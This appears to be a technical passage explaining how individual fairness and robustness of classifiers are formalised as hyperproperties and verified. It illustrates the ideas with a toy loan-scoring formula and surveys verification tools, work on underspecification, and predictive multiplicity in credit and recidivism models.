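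Steinke and colleagues had acknowledged that their selection reduced the confidence of their results. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated that experiment with valid methods, the lower limit fell from 0.55 to 0.36 for a proved upper limit of 1, and from 3.57 to about 3.1 for a proved upper limit of 8. A later one-run method by Mahloujifar and colleagues still gave 4.39 in the second case after correction. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend dividing the canaries into several groups as a default. The auditor uses each group in turn to choose the number of guesses and the other groups to calculate the lower limit. The auditor can then report the highest limit after adjusting the confidence level for the number of groups.

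## A credit classifier: robustness and individual fairness

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a published result. Some fairness requirements have a similar form, because they limit how much one attribute of a person can change a decision. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 3 × years − 4 × g

Income is in thousands of euros a year, years is the time in the current job, and g is a sensitive attribute, such as gender, recorded as 0 or 1. The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 30. An applicant who earns 50,000 euros and has held her job for two years scores 25 + 6 = 31 if g is 0, so the bank approves. If only g changes to 1, her score falls to 27 and the bank refuses. The same change reverses the decision for every applicant whose score without the last term is at least 30 but below 34.

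This classifier violates noninterference when we treat g as the high input and the decision as the low output. The aim is to stop g from affecting the decision; the bank does not need to keep g secret.

### Fairness and robustness as formulas

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a general definition of individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), based on the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their classifier M may make random choices, so M(x) is a probability distribution over decisions about applicant x. For any two applicants x and y, they require

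D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different the applicants are for the task, and D is the statistical distance between the two distributions. For a loan, D is the difference between the applicants' chances of approval. If d is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A deterministic classifier approves with probability 0 or 1, so it may treat two applicants differently only if d is 1.

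The definition does not specify how to choose d. Work on neural networks usually avoids this choice by requiring the same decision for any two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, as *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains. A bank can satisfy this version by deleting g from the formula, even if members of one group have, on average, spent less time in their current jobs. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) adds that a classifier receives only a representation of each person, which may be inadequate and therefore unfair.

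Robustness requires that small changes to an input not change the decision. In the table, f(x) is the decision about x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs x and x′, and ε is the largest change that counts as small.

| Requirement | Formula | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, fixed label c | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = c | 1 |
| Local robustness, label of the center x₀ | ∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀) | 2 |
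| Global robustness | ∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) | 2 |
| Individual fairness | ∀x, x′ that differ only in g: f(x) = f(x′) | 2 |

A trace of a classifier is an input together with the resulting decision. Local robustness with a fixed label is a trace property, because a single nearby input with the wrong decision violates it. The other three requirements are 2-safety hyperproperties. They are not trace properties, by the same argument as for noninterference, with the two constant printers replaced by a classifier that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone.

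Authors make these distinctions differently. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) distinguishes robustness relative to the network's output at the center from robustness relative to a true label. Many others write the formula with f(x₀) and still call it a trace property or an ordinary safety property. This does little harm when the network is fixed, because a verifier can run the network once on x₀ and use the result as c. It matters more for a requirement on untrained networks, since f(x₀) is then unknown.

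Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use "hyper-properties" for requirements that cover every input, not just those near the data. Taken literally, this usage would include the rule that a network always be at least 60% confident, even though one can check that rule one run at a time.

An auditor can check individual fairness for one applicant by rerunning the classifier with g changed. Monitoring Dwork's general condition is harder. As *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* points out, a monitor may have to compare each input with all the others.

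### Two linked copies of a network

To check fairness for all applicants, a verifier can use self-composition, giving the two copies the same income and years but different values of g. For the bank's formula, the two scores always differ by 4, so the verifier only has to look for an applicant with one score at or above 30 and the other below it.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the same construction for neural networks. A typical network has layers of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases and is linear in each. A network with 50 such units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, and two copies of it have up to 2¹⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation required still grows quickly with network size. VNN-LIB,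 the usual format for stating verification problems, is also designed for one run of one network, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that it cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling.

### Decision boundaries and confidence

A classifier with continuous inputs can satisfy strict global robustness only if it gives everyone the same answer, which makes it useless. Of two applicants with two years in the job and g = 0, the bank approves the one who earns 48,000 euros and refuses the one who earns 47,999. Every classifier that makes both decisions has such a pair, because a path from an approved applicant to a refused one can be divided into steps no larger than ε. The decision must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step violate the requirement.

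Individual fairness avoids this problem if all the other features stay exactly equal. It has the same problem if they may differ slightly.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore ignore decisions that the network makes with low confidence. A classifying network usually ends with a softmax function, which turns its outputs into probabilities for the possible classes, and its confidence is the largest of these. For a threshold κ, they require

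∀x, x′: similar(x, x′) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

For robustness, "similar" means that each feature differs by at most its tolerance. For fairness, the sensitive attribute must also differ.

Suppose the bank's classifier assigns approval a probability of 1/(1 + e^(30 − score)). If income may vary by up to 2,000 euros, the score changes by at most 1 point. An applicant whose decision changes is therefore within 1 point of the cutoff, where confidence is at most 0.73, so the classifier is robust for κ = 0.75. Changing g moves the score by 4 points, so fairness holds only if κ is at least about 0.98. For example, the classifier approves the applicant from the beginning with confidence 0.73 if g is 0 and refuses her with confidence 0.95 if g is 1, so this pair violates fairness for κ = 0.9.

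Athavale and colleagues tested their method on four networks with up to 50 units each. One predicts credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 applicants. Another uses data from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their fairness results were as follows:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
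| German credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | refuted | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | refuted | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | undecided | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

The solver handles only piecewise linear functions, so the method approximates softmax, which leaves one result undecided. The approximation error is negligible for two classes but about 0.17 for the three classes of the COMPAS network. The solver reported a counterexample at a confidence of 0.99, but the network's true confidence on it was 0.969.

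The credit results are nearly as strong as strict fairness, because with two classes confidence is never below 0.5. But the network was right only 71% of the time, and approving everyone would be right 70% of the time, since 700 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants are good risks.

The credit network had counterexamples to global robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and was proved globally robust at thresholds above 0.75. Two other two-class networks, which predict income and bar exam results, passed at every threshold above 0.5. By the argument about small steps, though, a network that passes so close to the strict requirement can hardly be using its continuous inputs to decide.

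A proof can also be empty if its confidence threshold is so high that the network never reaches it. Athavale and colleagues did not check whether any input reaches the thresholds used in their proofs, so the result at 0.999 may cover few people or none.

### Logic gates, training and branching

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) made that check for fairness on networks built from logic gates instead of the usual units. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, and training chooses its type. Both copies of the network and the fairness requirement then become one logical formula, which a standard solver can test without approximating softmax.

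They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, five times for each size, and searched for the lowest threshold at which each network is fair. For ethnicity and gender, almost every search finished within the eight-hour limit, except on German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer, where only one did. Individual checks could be much faster, taking less than 10 seconds each on a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German credit network with 50. The credit network was fair with respect to age at every threshold.

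Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the running times of Athavale and colleagues, even after substantial communication between the teams. Some checks that had reportedly taken less than a minute took several minutes.

Instead of checking a finished network, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, build the requirement into training. They place two simple models around a complex network, one as a lower bound and one as an upper bound, and clip the network's internal values to stay between them. The method then works as follows:

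1. A solver searches for two inputs that could violate the requirement, using only the simple models.
2. Training adjusts the weights to remove the violation.
3. These steps repeat until the solver proves that no violation is possible.

Clipping keeps the complex network within the bounds, so the proof covers that network too. Clipping may also rule out some networks that would have been safe.

They proved that every network in their experiments satisfied the required property. For fairness, they required that changing a person's recorded race alter the network's score by at most a chosen amount. Even a small change in score can still change the decision. If the bank reduced the effect of g from 4 points to 1, applicants within a 1-point band would still get different decisions depending on g. On three datasets, the networks were more accurate than those of an earlier method, CertiFair, and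 similarly fair or fairer.

The robustness task was to recognize the digit zero in handwritten images when each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. SMiLE got 90.6% of the images right with a proof that no such change could alter the answer, compared with 99.0% for CROWN-IBP, a specialized method. However, SMiLE trained in about half the time (7,717 seconds against 14,138) and classified and checked 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds instead of 11.2.

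For larger networks, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that starts with bounds on how much each unit can differ between the two copies. If these bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, SABRE picks a unit and considers negative and positive differences separately. Each case allows tighter bounds, and SABRE can split it again.

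They tried 817 robustness problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 units, up to 190 times as many as in the networks of Athavale and colleagues. Bounds without splitting verified 115 problems. SABRE, which splits on differences, verified another 204 and left 498 unresolved within time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours. Two versions that split on single units instead verified 93 and 98, although splitting on single units worked better on one set of photographs.

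These problems limit the difference between two outputs instead of requiring the same class, so a network with decision boundaries can still meet the requirement. But for the image networks, "global" covers only a small region around one image, in which each pixel may vary by 2 to 12 of 256 brightness levels. The problems for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, cover ranges of operating conditions. The tool and its starting bounds together verified 109 of these 230 problems.

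### Where free choice returns

The refinement paradox does not arise for a fixed deterministic network. The network has one trace for each input, so an implementer has no nondeterminism to resolve. Even if traces were removed, fairness and robustness would still hold, because they are 2-safety requirements, which are subset closed. A deployed network can still differ from the verified one, for instance because the verifier uses real arithmetic and the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Such a difference changes traces rather than removing them, so it is not refinement.

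A specification leaves a free choice again if it is a training target, such as 95% accuracy. Many networks meet such a target, and training picks one of them. Suppose the bank's past applicants include 60 people with g = 1 whose score without the last term is between 30 and 34, and half of them repaid their loans. The bank's formula refuses all 60 and the same formula without g approves all 60, so each is wrong about 30 people. The two formulas agree on everyone else, so they are equally accurate, but only the one without g is fair.

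The paradox returns if we read the specification as a list of allowed traces. For almost any applicant, some classifier with 95% accuracy approves the application and another refuses it, whatever the value of g. The combined list therefore satisfies generalized noninterference, but a classifier that relies on g refines it. If we read the specification as a set of classifiers instead, there is no paradox, because the set includes unfair classifiers and so never guaranteed fairness.

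D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which models would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

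D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in the use of gender. In one task, models rated how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then measured how strongly each model's associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. Across 100 models, this correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although the models' scores on the ordinary task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

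The evidence was weaker for ten models that classify skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain most of the variation. Only one skin type showed a difference that seemed systematic (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The accurate models differ in how much they use gender. If using gender improved accuracy on the training data, they would all use it to a similar degree. These failures therefore do not come from a conflict between accuracy and good behavior, and developers may be able to require less reliance on gender without losing accuracy.

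Ordinary test data may not reveal whether gender influences a credit model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in a dataset, though gender influenced one model while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. To tell them apart, an auditor has to construct applicants who are not in the dataset.

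### How many decisions depend on the model

Model multiplicity, where several models have nearly equal accuracy, can make individual decisions arbitrary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would approve. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that the random seed determined the predictions for some patients in medical tasks.

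Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured the effect in COMPAS data by searching for competing models within 1% of the best model's accuracy. For 44% of people, at least one competing model gave a different prediction. According to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), switching to a single competing model could change more than 17% of the predictions.

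A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found more agreement. It used records of more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia to build 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people in the test data, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the decision boundary.

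The results are closer than they look. At least one of the 78 models gave a dissenting prediction for about 30% of people, compared with 44% in the earlier study, which searched all the allowed models for dissent. Singh and Castillo also suggest that their extra requirements reduced disagreement. Their models' error rates had to differ little between groups, and signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score.

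Models can disagree even when each one is individually fair. If the bank drops g from its formula, cutoffs of 30 and 31 both give individually fair classifiers, but they disagree about anyone who scores 30.5. The bank still has to justify its choice of cutoff to that applicant.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. This rule is individually fair if every model is, because changing the sensitive attribute then changes none of the scores, including the lowest. On the test data, the rule wrongly labeled 28% of those who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for a typical single model. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single model.

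Having many good models can also be useful. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the set of near-optimal models changes only gradually when the data change slightly, so developers can look for a replacement within the existing set. They can also search that set for a fair or robust model.
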